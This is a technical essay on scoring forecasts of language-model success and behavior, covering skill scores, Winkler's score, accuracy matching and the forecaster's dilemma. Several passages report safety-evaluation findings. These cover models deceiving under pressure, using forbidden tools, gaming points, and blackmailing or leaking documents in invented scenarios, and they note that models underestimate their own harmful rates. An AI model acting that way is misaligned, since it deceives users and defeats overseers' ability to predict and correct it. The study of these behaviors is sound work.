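Medical statisticians have criticized averaging over every possible value of c, because hardly anyone considers rejecting a case nearly as bad as suffering an error. Flores and colleagues respond with versions of the Brier score and log loss that average only over a plausible range. Suppose an error is between 10 and 100 times as bad as a rejection, so that c lies between 0.01 and 0.1. The average losses per question, in units of one error, are then as follows.

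| Predictor | Average loss, all values of c | Average loss, c from 0.01 to 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.045 | 0.050 |
| B | 0.032 | 0.021 |
| C | 0.046 | 0.060 |
| D | 0.050 | 0.095 |

Over the full range, D's loss is only 11 percent higher than A's, because most values of c belong to users who would accept everything anyway. Over the plausible range, D's loss is nearly twice A's. An evaluator who can specify a plausible range should use it and fix it before seeing the results, since a different range can change which of two predictors, such as A and C, ranks higher.

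Flores and colleagues also used a language model to sort 2,610 papers from three 2024 machine learning conferences, to see which measures researchers report. Accuracy was the most common measure for yes-or-no classifiers at two of the conferences and AUROC at the third, which specializes in health. Proper scores were rare at all three.

### Costs that differ from question to question

All of these calculations assume that every error is equally harmful. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption. Its benchmark has 15,000 questions, half of them answerable and half that a model should refuse, for example because they rest on a false premise. Language models compared the questions in groups of four and picked those where a mistake would do the most and the least harm. On a sample of 1,500 questions, the resulting ranking correlated at 0.71 with the judgments of 25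 people.

A correct answer or a justified refusal earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses L points, where L is set for each question, and an unnecessary refusal loses 2 points. If a question is answerable and the model has probability p of being right, answering is better when p is at least (L − 2)/(L + 1). This threshold is 0.73 for a question with L = 10 and 0.94 for one with L = 50. A single threshold for all questions would be too strict for the first or too lenient for the second.

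The overall score, UtilityAUC, resembles the area under an accuracy-rejection curve, with points in place of right answers. It runs from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). Among 20 recent models, the more accurate ones did not reliably score higher. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75 percent of the answerable questions correctly, compared with 61 percent for GPT-5, but it refused only 62 percent of the questions it should have refused, compared with 80 percent for GPT-5. Its UtilityAUC was 0.730, slightly lower than GPT-5's 0.735. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored highest, at 0.823. It was about as accurate as GPT-5 on answerable questions but refused 92 percent of the questions it should have refused. Letting models reason at length raised their accuracy on answerable questions by 7 to 18 percentage points, but it also made them attempt more questions that had no good answer. For three of the four models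 tested, UtilityAUC fell or barely improved.

We can learn little about graded forecasts from these scores, because in the main comparison Lei and colleagues ranked responses only by whether the model had answered or refused, which left all the answers tied. They also asked five models to state their confidence on 3,000 questions and ranked the responses by it. UtilityAUC rose by 0.03 to 0.07 for each model, so the stated confidence contained useful information that the choice between answering and refusing did not.

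Half of the benchmark's questions call for a refusal, which favors cautious models more than ordinary use probably would. The ranking of the 20 models also depends on the penalty for an unnecessary refusal. It was fairly stable for penalties between 0.5 and 4, but changed substantially from 16 upward, where models that attempt more questions moved up.

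## Correcting scores when the model is nearly always right

When a subject model becomes more accurate, most scores for its predictor improve too, even if the predictor has learned nothing about individual cases. An evaluator comparing predictors of two different models therefore needs to know how much of each score comes from the model's accuracy. The easiest way to find out is to track the score of A, the constant predictor, as the base accuracy rises.

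### What a constant predictor scores at each accuracy

| Base accuracy | Brier score | Log loss, nats | ECE | Accuracy after rejection | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.2500 | 0.693 | 0 | 50% | 0.5 |
| 60% | 0.2400 | 0.673 | 0 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.0900 | 0.325 | 0 | 90% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 0.0099 | 0.056 | 0 | 99% | 0.5 |

The Brier score in each row is b(1 − b), where b is the base accuracy. As b rises from 90 to 99 percent, the Brier score falls to about a ninth of its value and log loss falls to about a sixth. ECE is perfect in every row, and accuracy after rejection stays at b. Only AUROC shows that the predictor can't tell one case from another.

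When a model is right 99 percent of the time, a predictor that gives every answer a 99 percent chance of being correct gets a Brier score of 0.0099, while one that predicts every outcome perfectly gets 0. Rounded to two decimals, these scores are 0.01 and 0.00, and readers would probably think both predictors were excellent.

A useful predictor of a weaker model looks much worse. Suppose a model answers 60 percent of questions correctly. Its predictor, E, forecasts a 0.90 chance of a correct answer on 60 percent of the questions and a 0.15 chance on the rest, and both forecasts match the observed success rates.

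| Score | Constant predictor, model at 99% | E, model at 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.0099 | 0.105 |
| Log loss, nats | 0.056 | 0.364 |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy after rejecting 40% | 99% | 90% |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.875 |

E's Brier score is more than ten times the constant predictor's. Yet a user who rejects the questions that E rates lowest avoids 340 of every 400 failures, while the constant predictor doesn't help its user choose which questions to reject.

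### Skill scores

The usual correction divides a predictor's loss by the loss of a constant predictor for the same model:

skill score = 1 − (predictor's loss) / (constant predictor's loss)

A constant predictor scores 0, a perfect one scores 1, and one that does worse than the constant scores below 0. E's Brier skill is 1 − 0.105/0.24 = 0.56, while the constant predictor of the 99 percent model scores 0, so E now correctly ranks higher.

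With Murphy's decomposition, the Brier skill score becomes

Brier skill = (resolution − calibration error) / (b(1 − b)).

For a calibrated predictor, Brier skill is the share of the variance in the outcomes that the forecasts explain, or R². B's Brier skill is 0.0256/0.0900 = 0.28. Its log-loss skill is 0.34, the share of the initial 0.47 bits of uncertainty that its forecasts remove. C has a Brier skill of −0.02 and a log-loss skill of −0.13.

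An evaluator normally uses as the constant the base accuracy on the test itself, which the predictor could not have known in advance. This is slightly unfair to the predictor, but if the true rate is 0.90, a constant of 0.92 raises the reference loss by only 0.0004. A badly outdated constant distorts the score more. If the evaluator used 0.60, the accuracy of an earlier version of the model, the reference loss would be 0.18, and A would get a skill score of 0.50 just for knowing that the model had improved.

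Skill scores are also not quite proper on small tests, because the denominator depends on how many failures happen to occur. Suppose the reference is fixed at 0.90, and a predictor correctly believes that each of ten cases has a 90 percent chance of success. The reference loss adds up to 0.1 if there are no failures and 0.9 if there is one. Dividing by 0.1 gives tests without failures so much weight in the expected score that the predictor does best by reporting 0.98. With 100 cases, the best report is 0.91, and the distortion soon becomes negligible as the test grows. An evaluator should therefore compute one skill score for the whole test rather than average the skill scores of many small groups.

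### A comparison that needs each model's own baseline

*Blind Spots* shows why the correction matters. It asked three models to forecast their own success on command-line tasks, took five estimates per task from each model, and compared their average with the results of repeated attempts at the same task. On the easier of its two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 had a Brier score of 0.21, compared with 0.30 to 0.40 for two models with 9 billion parameters. The paper concludes that the small models are less calibrated. But GLM-5.2 also succeeded more often, so a constant predictor would also have had a lower Brier score for GLM-5.2 than for the small models.

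| Model | Success rate | Brier score of its forecasts | Brier score of a constant | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 72.8% | 0.21 | 0.198 | −0.06 |
| Tmax-9B | 55.1% | 0.30 | 0.247 | −0.21 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.0% | 0.40 | 0.244 | −0.64 |

The correction doesn't change the order, but about half of GLM-5.2's lead over Tmax-9B comes from its higher success rate. The corrected scores also show that, in all three cases, predicting the model's average success rate for every task would have beaten the model's own forecasts.

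Overconfidence explains most of this. The three models predicted average success rates of about 86, 77 and 80 percent, but their real success rates differed much more. Subtracting a model's average overconfidence from each of its forecasts would lower its Brier score by the square of that overconfidence. The scores would then be about 0.19, 0.25 and 0.26, all close to those of the constants. The forecasts therefore seem to contain little information about individual tasks, at least as stated. *Blind Spots* does not report AUROC, which would show whether the models ranked the tasks well.

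### Winkler's score

Winkler (1994), in *Evaluating Probabilities*, observed that the standard scoring rules are symmetric around one-half. A calibrated forecaster gets the worst expected score for events with a 50 percent chance and better expected scores for events that are nearly certain either way, so scores from different situations are hard to compare. He developed a family of asymmetric rules to correct this and applied one of them to a large set of precipitation forecasts.

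That rule starts from the Brier penalty. For a single case with forecast a and outcome v, the score is

The corrected score is [(b − v)² − (a − v)²] / β, where β = (1 − b)² if a is above b, and β = b² otherwise.

The numerator is the constant predictor's Brier penalty minus the predictor's own. The denominator is the largest possible gain for a forecast on the same side of b. Above b, this is the gain from forecasting 1 when the model succeeds, and below b, it is the gain from forecasting 0 when the model fails. Averaged over all cases, a constant predictor scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1, whatever the base accuracy. Pacchiardi and colleagues chose this score for PredictaBoard for this reason.

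If the evaluator fixes b in advance, the rule is strictly proper even on a small test. When the true chance of success is p, the expected score for a report a is [(b − p)² − (a − p)²]/β. An honest report, a = p, has an expected score of (b − p)²/β, which is never negative. Any other report has a lower expected score, and a report on the opposite side of b from p has a negative expected score.

| Predictor | Brier skill | Log-loss skill | Winkler's score |
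|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
| C | −0.02 | −0.13 | −0.21 |
| D | −0.11 | minus infinity | −1.00 |

All three scores rank the predictors in the same order, but B's Winkler score is almost twice its Brier skill. The Winkler score divides by β, which at 90 percent accuracy is 0.01 for forecasts above the base accuracy and 0.81 for forecasts below it, so forecasts above it get 81 times as much weight. B's forecast for easy questions is 0.08 above the base accuracy and scores 0.08²/0.01 = 0.64 per question on average. Its forecast for hard questions is 0.32 below and scores only 0.32²/0.81 = 0.13. Weighted by the number of questions, the average is 0.8 × 0.64 + 0.2 × 0.13 = 0.54. Easy questions account for 95 percent of B's Winkler score but only 20 percent of its resolution under the ordinary Brier score.

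This weighting may not suit a user who wants the predictor to flag failures. Two other calibrated predictors, F and S, illustrate this for the model that is right 90 percent of the time. F identifies likely failures by forecasting 0.10 for 50 questions, of which the model gets 5 right, and 0.94 for the other 950. S identifies safe questions by forecasting 0.99 for half of the test and 0.81 for the rest.

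| Predictor | Brier skill | Winkler's score | AUROC | Failures found by checking 50 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.72 | 45 |
| S | 0.09 | 0.41 | 0.75 | 9 or 10 |

A reviewer with time for 50 answers should choose F, even though Winkler's score is twice as high for S. S is better for some other users. If an error is 50 times as bad as a rejection, a user of F rejects everything, for a total loss of 1,000 (counting each rejection as 1), while a user of S accepts the 500 safest questions and has a loss of 750. If an error is only five times as bad, the loss is 325 with F and 500 with S. The Brier skill score is the better guide for the reviewer, and Winkler's score is better for a user who will accept only answers that are almost certainly right.

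The imbalance grows quickly with the model's accuracy. At 99 percent, forecasts above the base accuracy get 9,801 times as much weight as those below it. When the model is usually wrong, forecasts below the base accuracy get more weight instead. Scores for a strong model's predictor and a weak model's predictor can therefore reward opposite abilities, even though both run from 0 to 1.

Still, Winkler's score does one thing better than the skill scores. Suppose three subject models have different accuracies, but each has a predictor that separates successes from failures as well as B does. Each predictor is calibrated for its own model and uses only two forecast values. It gives the higher one to 87 percent of the successes and 16 percent of the failures.

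| Base accuracy | Brier score | Brier skill | Log-loss skill | Winkler's score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.120 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.856 |
| 90% | 0.064 | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.856 |
| 99% | 0.0095 | 0.04 | 0.23 | 0.57 | 0.856 |

AUROC doesn't change, and Winkler's score hardly does, but Brier skill falls from 0.50 to 0.04. At 99 percent accuracy, even the group with the lower forecast succeeds 94 percent of the time, so the squared difference between the forecasts and the base accuracy is tiny. Whether this is a defect depends on the purpose of the comparison. Users do learn less about any one case from the predictor of the 99 percent model, because it never comes close to forecasting a failure. But someone who looked only at Brier skill might discard a predictor that puts 84 percent of the failures into 14 percent of the cases. Log-loss skill falls much less, which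 is another reason to report it when failures are rare.

Brier skill, like the Brier score, hardly penalizes false certainty when the model is highly accurate. A predictor that always forecasts 1, as D does, has a Brier skill of −0.11 when the model is 90 percent accurate and −0.01 when it is 99 percent accurate. Winkler's score for the same predictor is −1 at every accuracy.

### Matching models on accuracy

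Skill scores adjust the score for the model's accuracy. Another approach is to adjust the data so that the models have equal accuracy before scoring. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) proposes three ways to do this for models that rate their confidence in their own answers.

Yang and colleagues argue that accuracy confounds comparisons of calibration. If two models both state 100 percent confidence in every answer, the more accurate one gets the better ECE and Brier score, although both express confidence in the same way. More generally, if two models have the same distribution of confidence on right answers and the same distribution on wrong ones, their Brier scores depend linearly on accuracy. The more accurate model scores better as long as confidence is further from 0 on wrong answers than from 100 percent on right ones, which is normal for overconfident models.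 They prove a similar result for ECE when both models are overconfident in every bin.

To test this, they compared eight pairs of model configurations on five datasets. Three pairs compared a small model with a larger one from the same family, and five compared a model that reasoned at length with the same model using little or no reasoning. Across the 40 combinations of pair and dataset, the difference in accuracy correlated at −0.67 with the difference in ECE (95 percent confidence interval −0.81 to −0.45), meaning that a larger lead in accuracy tended to come with a larger lead in calibration.

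The three matching methods work as follows:

- Instance alignment keeps only the questions that both models answered correctly or both answered wrongly. This typically left 78 percent of the questions, and never less than 55 percent.
- Distribution alignment keeps every question but reweights the more accurate model's results until its weighted accuracy equals the other model's. If the accuracies are b₁ and b₂, each right answer gets the weight b₂/b₁ and each wrong answer (1 − b₂)/(1 − b₁).
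- Candidate alignment has each model rate both models' answers to every question, so that the two models judge the same set of answers.

Yang and colleagues recommend distribution alignment as the default and instance alignment as a check on it. They count a reversal whenever the model that looked better calibrated on the raw scores looks worse after matching. Reversals occurred in up to 53 percent of cases comparing small models with large ones. The highest rate, 65 percent, was for models with and without long reasoning, when they measured confidence by the agreement among ten answers and used candidate alignment.

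Of the 720 comparisons, 265 reversed. Some were close enough that different questions could have changed the result. When the researchers redrew the test questions at random 2,000 times, 122 of the 265 reversals persisted in at least 95 percent of the draws. Those 122 are about one in six of all comparisons, which is too many to attribute to noise.

In one case, Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 72 billion parameters stated their confidence in answers to trivia questions. The larger model was right 71.7 percent of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.206, compared with 41.4 percent and 0.328 for the smaller model. Reweighting the larger model's results to 41.4 percent accuracy raised its ECE to 0.400, so the smaller model appeared better calibrated.

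A skill score leads to a different conclusion. The larger model's Brier score of 0.205 is about the same as a constant predictor's 0.203, a skill of −0.01. The smaller model's 0.312 is far worse than its constant predictor's 0.243, a skill of −0.29. The larger model therefore still ranks first after this correction for accuracy, though neither model's confidence ratings scored better than a constant. Skill also includes discrimination, so it measures something slightly different from ECE. Even so, an evaluator should be suspicious when one correction for accuracy reverses a ranking and another does not.

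### Why selecting cases by outcome penalizes honest forecasts

One simple test of the reweighting method is to apply it to B, a perfectly calibrated predictor whose subject model is right 90 percent of the time. Matching this model to one that is right 60 percent of the time means weighting each success by 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and each failure by 0.4/0.1 = 4.

| Questions | Weighted successes | Weighted failures | Weighted success rate | B's forecast |
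|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 522.7 | 64 | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Hard | 77.3 | 336 | 0.19 | 0.58 |

B now appears overconfident on both kinds of question, and its ECE rises from 0 to 0.215. B's forecasts haven't changed, but the weights have divided the odds of success in each group by six, which a predictor reporting its true estimates for the real questions could not account for. A predictor that forecast 0.89 for easy questions and 0.19 for hard ones would get an ECE of 0 after reweighting, but its Brier score on the real questions would be 0.102, slightly worse than D's.

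*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes the general problem behind this result. People often judge forecasters only after something extreme has happened. After the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009, an Italian court convicted six scientists of manslaughter for failing to warn the public, and a higher court later acquitted them. If forecasts count only when a disaster occurs, forecasters do best by always predicting disaster. Similarly, an evaluator who scored predictors only on the subject model's failures would favor those that always predict failure. On the 100 failures in the worked example, A has a Brier score of 0.81 and B has 0.44, but a predictor that gives every question a 10 percent chance of success has 0.01.

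Proper scoring rules give no protection against this. Lerch and colleagues cite a theorem by Gneiting and Ranjan that covers any proper score multiplied by a weight that depends on the outcome. For a yes-or-no event with probability p, where successes have weight w₁ and failures w₀, the report with the best expected score is

w₁p / (w₁p + w₀(1 − p)).

With weights of 0.67 and 4, this formula turns 0.98 into 0.89 and 0.58 into 0.19, the same values as in the table.

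In a simulation, Lerch and colleagues drew 10,000 numbers, each scattered around its own mean. One forecaster knew each mean and used it correctly. Another, the "extremist", always added 2.5 to it. Over all the numbers, the correct forecaster's mean squared error was 0.67 and the extremist's was 6.96. Over the largest 5 percent, the extremist had the lower error, 1.61 against 2.12. The extremist also had the better log score on this subset, even though the log score is proper when applied to all cases.

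The effect also appeared in forecasts of the US economy from 1985 to 2011. The model that did best over all quarters lost to a simpler one when the researchers scored only quarters of very low growth. When they scored only quarters of high inflation, all four models seemed to predict inflation better a year ahead than for the current quarter, which makes no sense.

The dilemma is worst when outcomes are hard to predict. If a forecaster knows nearly everything that determines the result, honest forecasts are close to the truth and still score best on the selected cases. Reweighting likewise has no effect on forecasts of 0 or 1 that come true, and it does the most harm to honest forecasts in between. Predictors of language model behavior are often only slightly better than chance, so evaluators in this field have particular reason to be careful.

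Instance alignment has the same weakness because it selects questions by their outcomes. Suppose a second subject model gets 80 percent of the easy questions and 20 percent of the hard ones right, and its predictor forecasts exactly these rates. Both predictors are then perfectly calibrated on the full test. But suppose the two models also succeed and fail independently within each kind of question. On the questions where they had the same outcome, B has an ECE of 0.054 and the second predictor has 0.178, so instance alignment wrongly ranks B as better calibrated.

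This objection does not apply to candidate alignment, which chooses answers without regard to whether they are right. The method does change the task, though, because a model that judges another model's answer is no longer forecasting its own success. The equivalent for external predictors is to have them all forecast the same cases for the same subject model, so that no correction for accuracy is needed. The 65 percent reversal rate came from candidate alignment, so it cannot be a result of the forecaster's dilemma.

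The argument that accuracy confounds ECE also seems weaker than the one about the Brier score. A calibrated predictor has an ECE of 0 at any accuracy. Two models with identical confidence on right and wrong answers but different accuracies can't both be calibrated, and the one with the lower ECE has stated probabilities closer to how often it is right. A model that always reports 100 percent confidence misleads its users less if it is right 90 percent of the time than if it is right 60 percent of the time. Yang and colleagues would correctly call this the same confidence behavior, but calibration also depends on how often the model is right.

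Yang and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Reweighting assumes that a model's confidence on right answers, and on wrong ones, would stay the same if its accuracy changed. B violates this assumption if harder questions lower its subject model's accuracy, because more of the right answers then come from hard questions, which B gives low forecasts. They tested only models with open weights and have not yet shown that their corrected rankings lead to better decisions about which answers to reject. They also say that evaluators should read the three methods together, because none is a complete solution.

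Matching cases on something known before the outcome is safer. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) shows that sorting forecasts by outcome is enough to bias an evaluation, and recommends grouping them by forecast and averaging the outcomes in each group, as a reliability diagram does. Lerch and colleagues also approve of grouping by forecast but conclude that the only real remedy is to score all the cases. Weighting by decision threshold remains safe because the weights depend on users' costs, not on the outcomes.

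Changing the mix of easy and hard questions is also safe, because B's ECE stays at 0 for any mix. With 50 easy and 950 hard questions, the subject model's accuracy would fall to 60 percent, the same target as before.

On that test, however, B's AUROC would fall from 0.856 to 0.54, and its Brier skill from 0.28 to 0.03. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend AUROC for comparing predictors of models with different accuracies, because the scores of a random and a perfect predictor don't depend on accuracy. Reweighting by outcome leaves AUROC unchanged, since AUROC depends only on how the forecasts are distributed among the successes and among the failures. But when nearly all the questions are equally hard, there are almost no differences in difficulty for B to detect, and the same forecasts score close to chance. Two AUROCs are therefore comparable only if both tests have a similar mix of cases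 that are easy and hard for the subject model.

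## Grading forecasts of which answer or behavior the model will produce

Besides whether a model will succeed or fail, a user may want to know which of several answers it will give, whether it will refuse a request, or how often it will mislead people after release. The Brier score and log loss extend easily to such forecasts. Choosing a fair baseline is harder, and so is allowing for a model that answers the same question differently each time.

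### Scores for several possible answers

Suppose a subject model answers one question many times and gives answer X 70 percent of the time, Y 20 percent and Z 10 percent. A forecast now consists of three probabilities that add up to 1. Log loss is still the negative logarithm of the probability given to the answer that occurred. The Brier score adds up the squared errors for all the possible answers:

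Brier score for one case = Σ (qₖ − vₖ)²

Here qₖ is the forecast probability of answer k, and vₖ is 1 for the answer the model gave and 0 for the others. This is Brier's original version, so its values can't be compared with the yes-or-no scores in earlier sections. Both rules remain strictly proper. *Beyond Sharpening* (2026) reverses the formula's sign and uses it to score the distribution of a model's own answers as a forecast of the correct answer.

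| Forecast for X / Y / Z | Log loss, nats | Brier score | Top answer occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 / 20 / 10 | 0.802 | 0.460 | 70% |
| 90 / 5 / 5 | 0.972 | 0.525 | 70% |
| 34 / 33 / 33 | 1.088 | 0.659 | 70% |

All three forecasts name X as the most likely answer, so an evaluator who only checks the top answer gives them the same grade. The proper scores rank the exact forecast first.

Log loss depends only on the probability given to the answer the model produces, while the Brier score also depends on how the forecast divides the remaining probability. If the model answers X, forecasts of 70/15/15 and 70/30/0 percent for X, Y and Z both have a log loss of 0.357, but their Brier scores are 0.135 and 0.180. When the list of answers is open-ended, a predictor will eventually give no probability to an answer that then occurs, which makes its log loss infinite. The evaluator therefore needs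 a category for "any other answer".

### The floor set by the model's own randomness

No predictor that sees only the question can average better than a log loss of 0.802 nats or a Brier score of 0.46 on this question, because the model's answers vary randomly. The lowest possible average log loss is the entropy of the model's answers. The lowest possible average Brier score is 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the true frequency of answer k. This is also the probability that two separate answers to the question differ.

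An evaluator can estimate the Brier floor by sampling several answers and counting the pairs that differ. If ten answers split 7, 2 and 1, then 23 of the 45 pairs differ, which gives an estimate of 0.51. Estimates for single questions are rough, but their average over many questions is accurate. Calculating the floor directly from the observed shares makes it 10% too low on average with ten samples, because small samples tend to miss rare answers. Entropy calculated from the observed shares is also too low, by about 0.1 nats in this example. An evaluator who overlooks this bias will think a predictor has more room for improvement than it does.

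The floor also limits skill scores. If the model answers a second question with X 10 percent of the time, Y 20 percent and Z 70 percent, a constant forecast of the overall frequencies across both questions, 40/20/40, has a log loss of 1.055 and a Brier score of 0.64. Even exact forecasts for both questions would have a skill of 0.24 on log loss and 0.28 on the Brier score. A predictor that forecasts 90/5/5 for the first question and 5/5/90 for the second has low skills of 0.08 and 0.18, which are still 33 and 64 percent of the achievable improvement.

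A predictor that sees more of the process has a lower minimum expected loss. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about the same case five times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. Differences between the pieces of reasoning typically accounted for about half the variance in the stated probabilities. A monitor that can read the reasoning should therefore beat the best possible forecast from the question alone, and this advantage is only weak evidence of skill.

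### Baselines that never consult the model

The simplest baseline always forecasts the most common answer, or, if the score needs probabilities, the overall frequency of each answer.

A second baseline uses the measured behavior of other models, which can be informative. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 23 scales to classify how 18 models carried out 86 everyday tasks. One scale records whether the agent asks the user questions before its first answer, after it, both or never. The paper calculated two models' similarity on each scale as 1 minus half the sum of the absolute differences between their label frequencies, then averaged the results over the scales. By this measure, forecasts of 70/20/10 percent and 90/5/5 percent have a similarity of 0.80.

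The average similarity over all pairs of models was also 0.80. It was 0.93 within the GPT-5.6 family and 0.91 within the Qwen family, but only 0.77 among the Claude models. Someone with measurements of one GPT-5.6 model could therefore forecast the behavior of another quite accurately without running it. When Song and colleagues asked the models to describe their own typical behavior, the descriptions matched the most common observed behavior on only about half of the scales.

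The third baseline is a generic description of an AI assistant. An evaluator asks the same question about "capable AI agents in general" instead of about the model. If the generic answer predicts the model's behavior just as well, the model's answer about itself gives no evidence of self-knowledge.

### Do models' descriptions of themselves predict their behavior?

*Strangers to Themselves* compares self-descriptions with the second and third baselines. It covers six small or mid-size models and three frontier models, the latter with and without reasoning, on nine tests:

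- accuracy on academic questions;
- abandoning a correct answer when the user insists on another one;
- choosing an answer the model believes is wrong because it earns more points;
- favoring or disfavoring applicants for loans, jobs or parole by their demographic group;
- using a forbidden tool under pressure;
- asserting something the model does not believe, also under pressure;
- breaking an airline's policy in simulated customer service;
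- handing the airline's customer over to a human;
- blackmail, leaking documents or letting someone die in invented workplace scenarios.

In the final evaluation, each test has 7 to 33 conditions. In the second test, for example, each condition is an academic subject, and the measured rate is the share of correct answers in that subject that the model abandons. A predictor forecasts the rate for each condition. Its score is the Pearson correlation between forecast and measured rates, averaged over all combinations of model and test. A correlation of 1 means the measured rates rise linearly with the forecasts, and constant forecasts count as 0.

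These correlation coefficients measure how well forecasts predict which conditions produce more of a behavior. They don't measure the share of predictions that were correct, or whether the forecasts were too high or too low overall. For example, forecasts of 1, 2 and 3 percent correlate perfectly with real rates of 10, 20 and 30 percent.

| Source of the forecast | Information given | Mean correlation |
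|---|---|---|
| Model, about itself | Description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Model, about AI agents in general | Description of the situation | 0.16 |
| Model, about itself | Exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Model, about AI agents in general | Exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models, about themselves (average) | Exact test questions | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behavior (average) | Their results on the same conditions | 0.53 |

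Even a perfect predictor could not reach a correlation of 1, because the measured rates come from limited samples. The researchers simulated this noise to find the highest possible correlation for each combination of model and test, and dropped combinations with too little reliable variation. Predictions by models that saw the exact questions typically reached 27 percent of this ceiling, while using the average behavior of other models as the prediction reached 69 percent.

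The gap between 0.35 and 0.24 somewhat overstates the case against self-knowledge, because the 0.35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which removes noise that a single model's answer still contains. A fairer comparison scores each model's answers against its own behavior and then against every other model's. The correlations were 0.27 for its own behavior and 0.25 for the others', a difference small enough to still count against self-knowledge.

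A small self-advantage would mean little if all models behaved alike, because no model would have distinctive behavior to predict. That is nearly true of academic accuracy, where the researchers estimate that only about 4 percent of the reliable variation is specific to each model. The figure is about 97 percent for breaking airline policy, where other models' behavior was useless as a predictor (−0.09) and the models' own forecasts were hardly better (0.11). But this test had only seven conditions, and the models saw just the start of a long interaction, so their poor forecasts may reflect the difficulty of the task.

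On the six tests where a high rate is harmful, models that worked from a description forecast rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. Correlation does not detect errors in the overall level of forecasts, so the study also reports the average signed error, which was −19 points for these self-forecasts and −1 point for the average behavior of other models.

Training four models on records of their own behavior made them better at predicting only that kind of behavior. The training also changed how they behaved, so their forecasts partly described their behavior before training.

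### Predicting actions from an inferred belief

Smolin and Wilder obtained much better forecasts by asking about one case at a time. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is a werewolf, and which version of a survey experiment would produce the higher average response. For every case, they used three prompts to ask how likely the event was and 13 to ask for a decision, such as whether to screen the patient if the chance of disease is at least 10 percent.

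They then tried to explain all 16 responses with a single number z between 0 and 1, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief. For a yes-or-no decision, the assumed relationship is

log-odds of "yes" = α + β × log-odds of z

The researchers estimated α and β for each prompt from training cases. On new cases, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and predicted the decisions, then did the reverse. Smolin and Wilder report a concordance index, which extends AUROC to outcomes with more than two values, and R², the share of variance explained. For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95 and R² between 60 and 90 percent, but weaker models did much worse.

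With parameters estimated from two of the areas, the rule also predicted the strongest models' decisions in the third with an AUROC close to 1. For the best models, inferring the belief from one stated probability gave over 90 percent of the above-chance concordance obtained from all the other responses.

The baselines are weaker than those in *Strangers to Themselves*. Concordance is compared with chance, which is 0.5. R² compares the forecasts with each prompt's average response, so for yes-or-no decisions it is a Brier skill score. Neither baseline uses any information about the individual case. An elderly patient with diabetes is an obvious candidate for screening, so another model's answers might predict the decision nearly as well as the model's own. The results are good evidence that capable models answer related questions consistently, but they don't show that the inferred belief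 is particular to one model.

The two studies are compatible. A model can state a probability for one patient and then act on it, yet have no record of how often it gives in to users across hundreds of conversations. Asking a model for a probability first may help predict what it will do in a specific case, but its account of its general habits is not reliable.

### Forecasting unwanted behavior before the first word

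A model's activations while it reads a prompt can also be used to predict what it is about to do. In *Context-Answer Metamodels*, He and Jiralerspong (2026) trained predictors to forecast the average activation over an answer before the model began writing it. They used up to 500,000 prompts and sampled four answers to each. In the main comparison, their best type of network explained 87 percent of the variance between prompts on ordinary chat, 73 percent on prompts chosen to provoke strange behavior, and 68 percent on prompts with strict formatting instructions.

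These percentages concern activations, and a forecast can get most of an activation right while missing the part that matters for behavior. He and Jiralerspong therefore trained simple classifiers to detect unwanted behavior from the activations of real answers, then applied them to the forecast activations. GPT-6 Luna labeled the behaviors, which included deception and failures related to self-harm or eating disorders. For this test, they included some of the strange-behavior prompts in the training data and kept 532 others for evaluation.

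The main score was the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC), which summarizes precision over all levels of recall. Precision is the share of flagged answers that show the behavior, and recall is the share of all answers showing the behavior that the predictor flags. A random ranking scores about the base rate of the behavior, so an AUPRC of 0.30 is no better than chance for a behavior found in 30 percent of answers but far better than chance for one found in 1 percent.

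He and Jiralerspong compared their forecasts with this base rate and with a stronger baseline that predicts the behavior directly from the prompt's activations. The same network beat the direct predictor for all four groups of behaviors, though some of the gains were small. Forecasting an answer first thus seems to help a little. Each of these predictors gave the same probability to all four answers to a prompt. For reference, the researchers also report the score of a classifier that reads each finished answer.

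They also trained predictors to forecast the whole spread of possible answers, and graded them with the energy score:

energy score = E‖X − Y‖ − ½ E‖X − X′‖

X and X′ are two random draws from the forecast, Y is the real answer's activation, and the bars denote distance. The first term rewards forecasts close to the real answer, and the second removes the incentive to forecast too little variety. When the forecast covers a list of distinct answers, and the distance is 0 between identical answers and 1 between different ones, the energy score is half the Brier score.

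Energy scores can't be compared across subject models, because their scale depends on each model's activations. One type of predictor scored 0.072 for Qwen3.5 and 0.011 for Gemma 4, where lower is better. But when its forecasts were used to rank prompts by how much the answers varied, the correlation with the actual ranking was 0.83 for Qwen3.5 and only 0.01 for Gemma 4.

### Forecasting how often a behavior will occur after release

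Developers often need a forecast for a whole population of conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one method. The company takes recent conversations with the current model, removes the last reply from each, and has the new model write a replacement. The forecast for each unwanted behavior is the share of new replies in which a grading model finds it. After release, the same grader measures the real rate.

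OpenAI tested the method on three releases, from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, using about 1.3 million conversations. It reports a median error factor of 1.5, so half of the forecasts were between two thirds and one and a half times the real rate. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, also reports that the simulation was right 92 percent of the time about whether a behavior would become more or less common.

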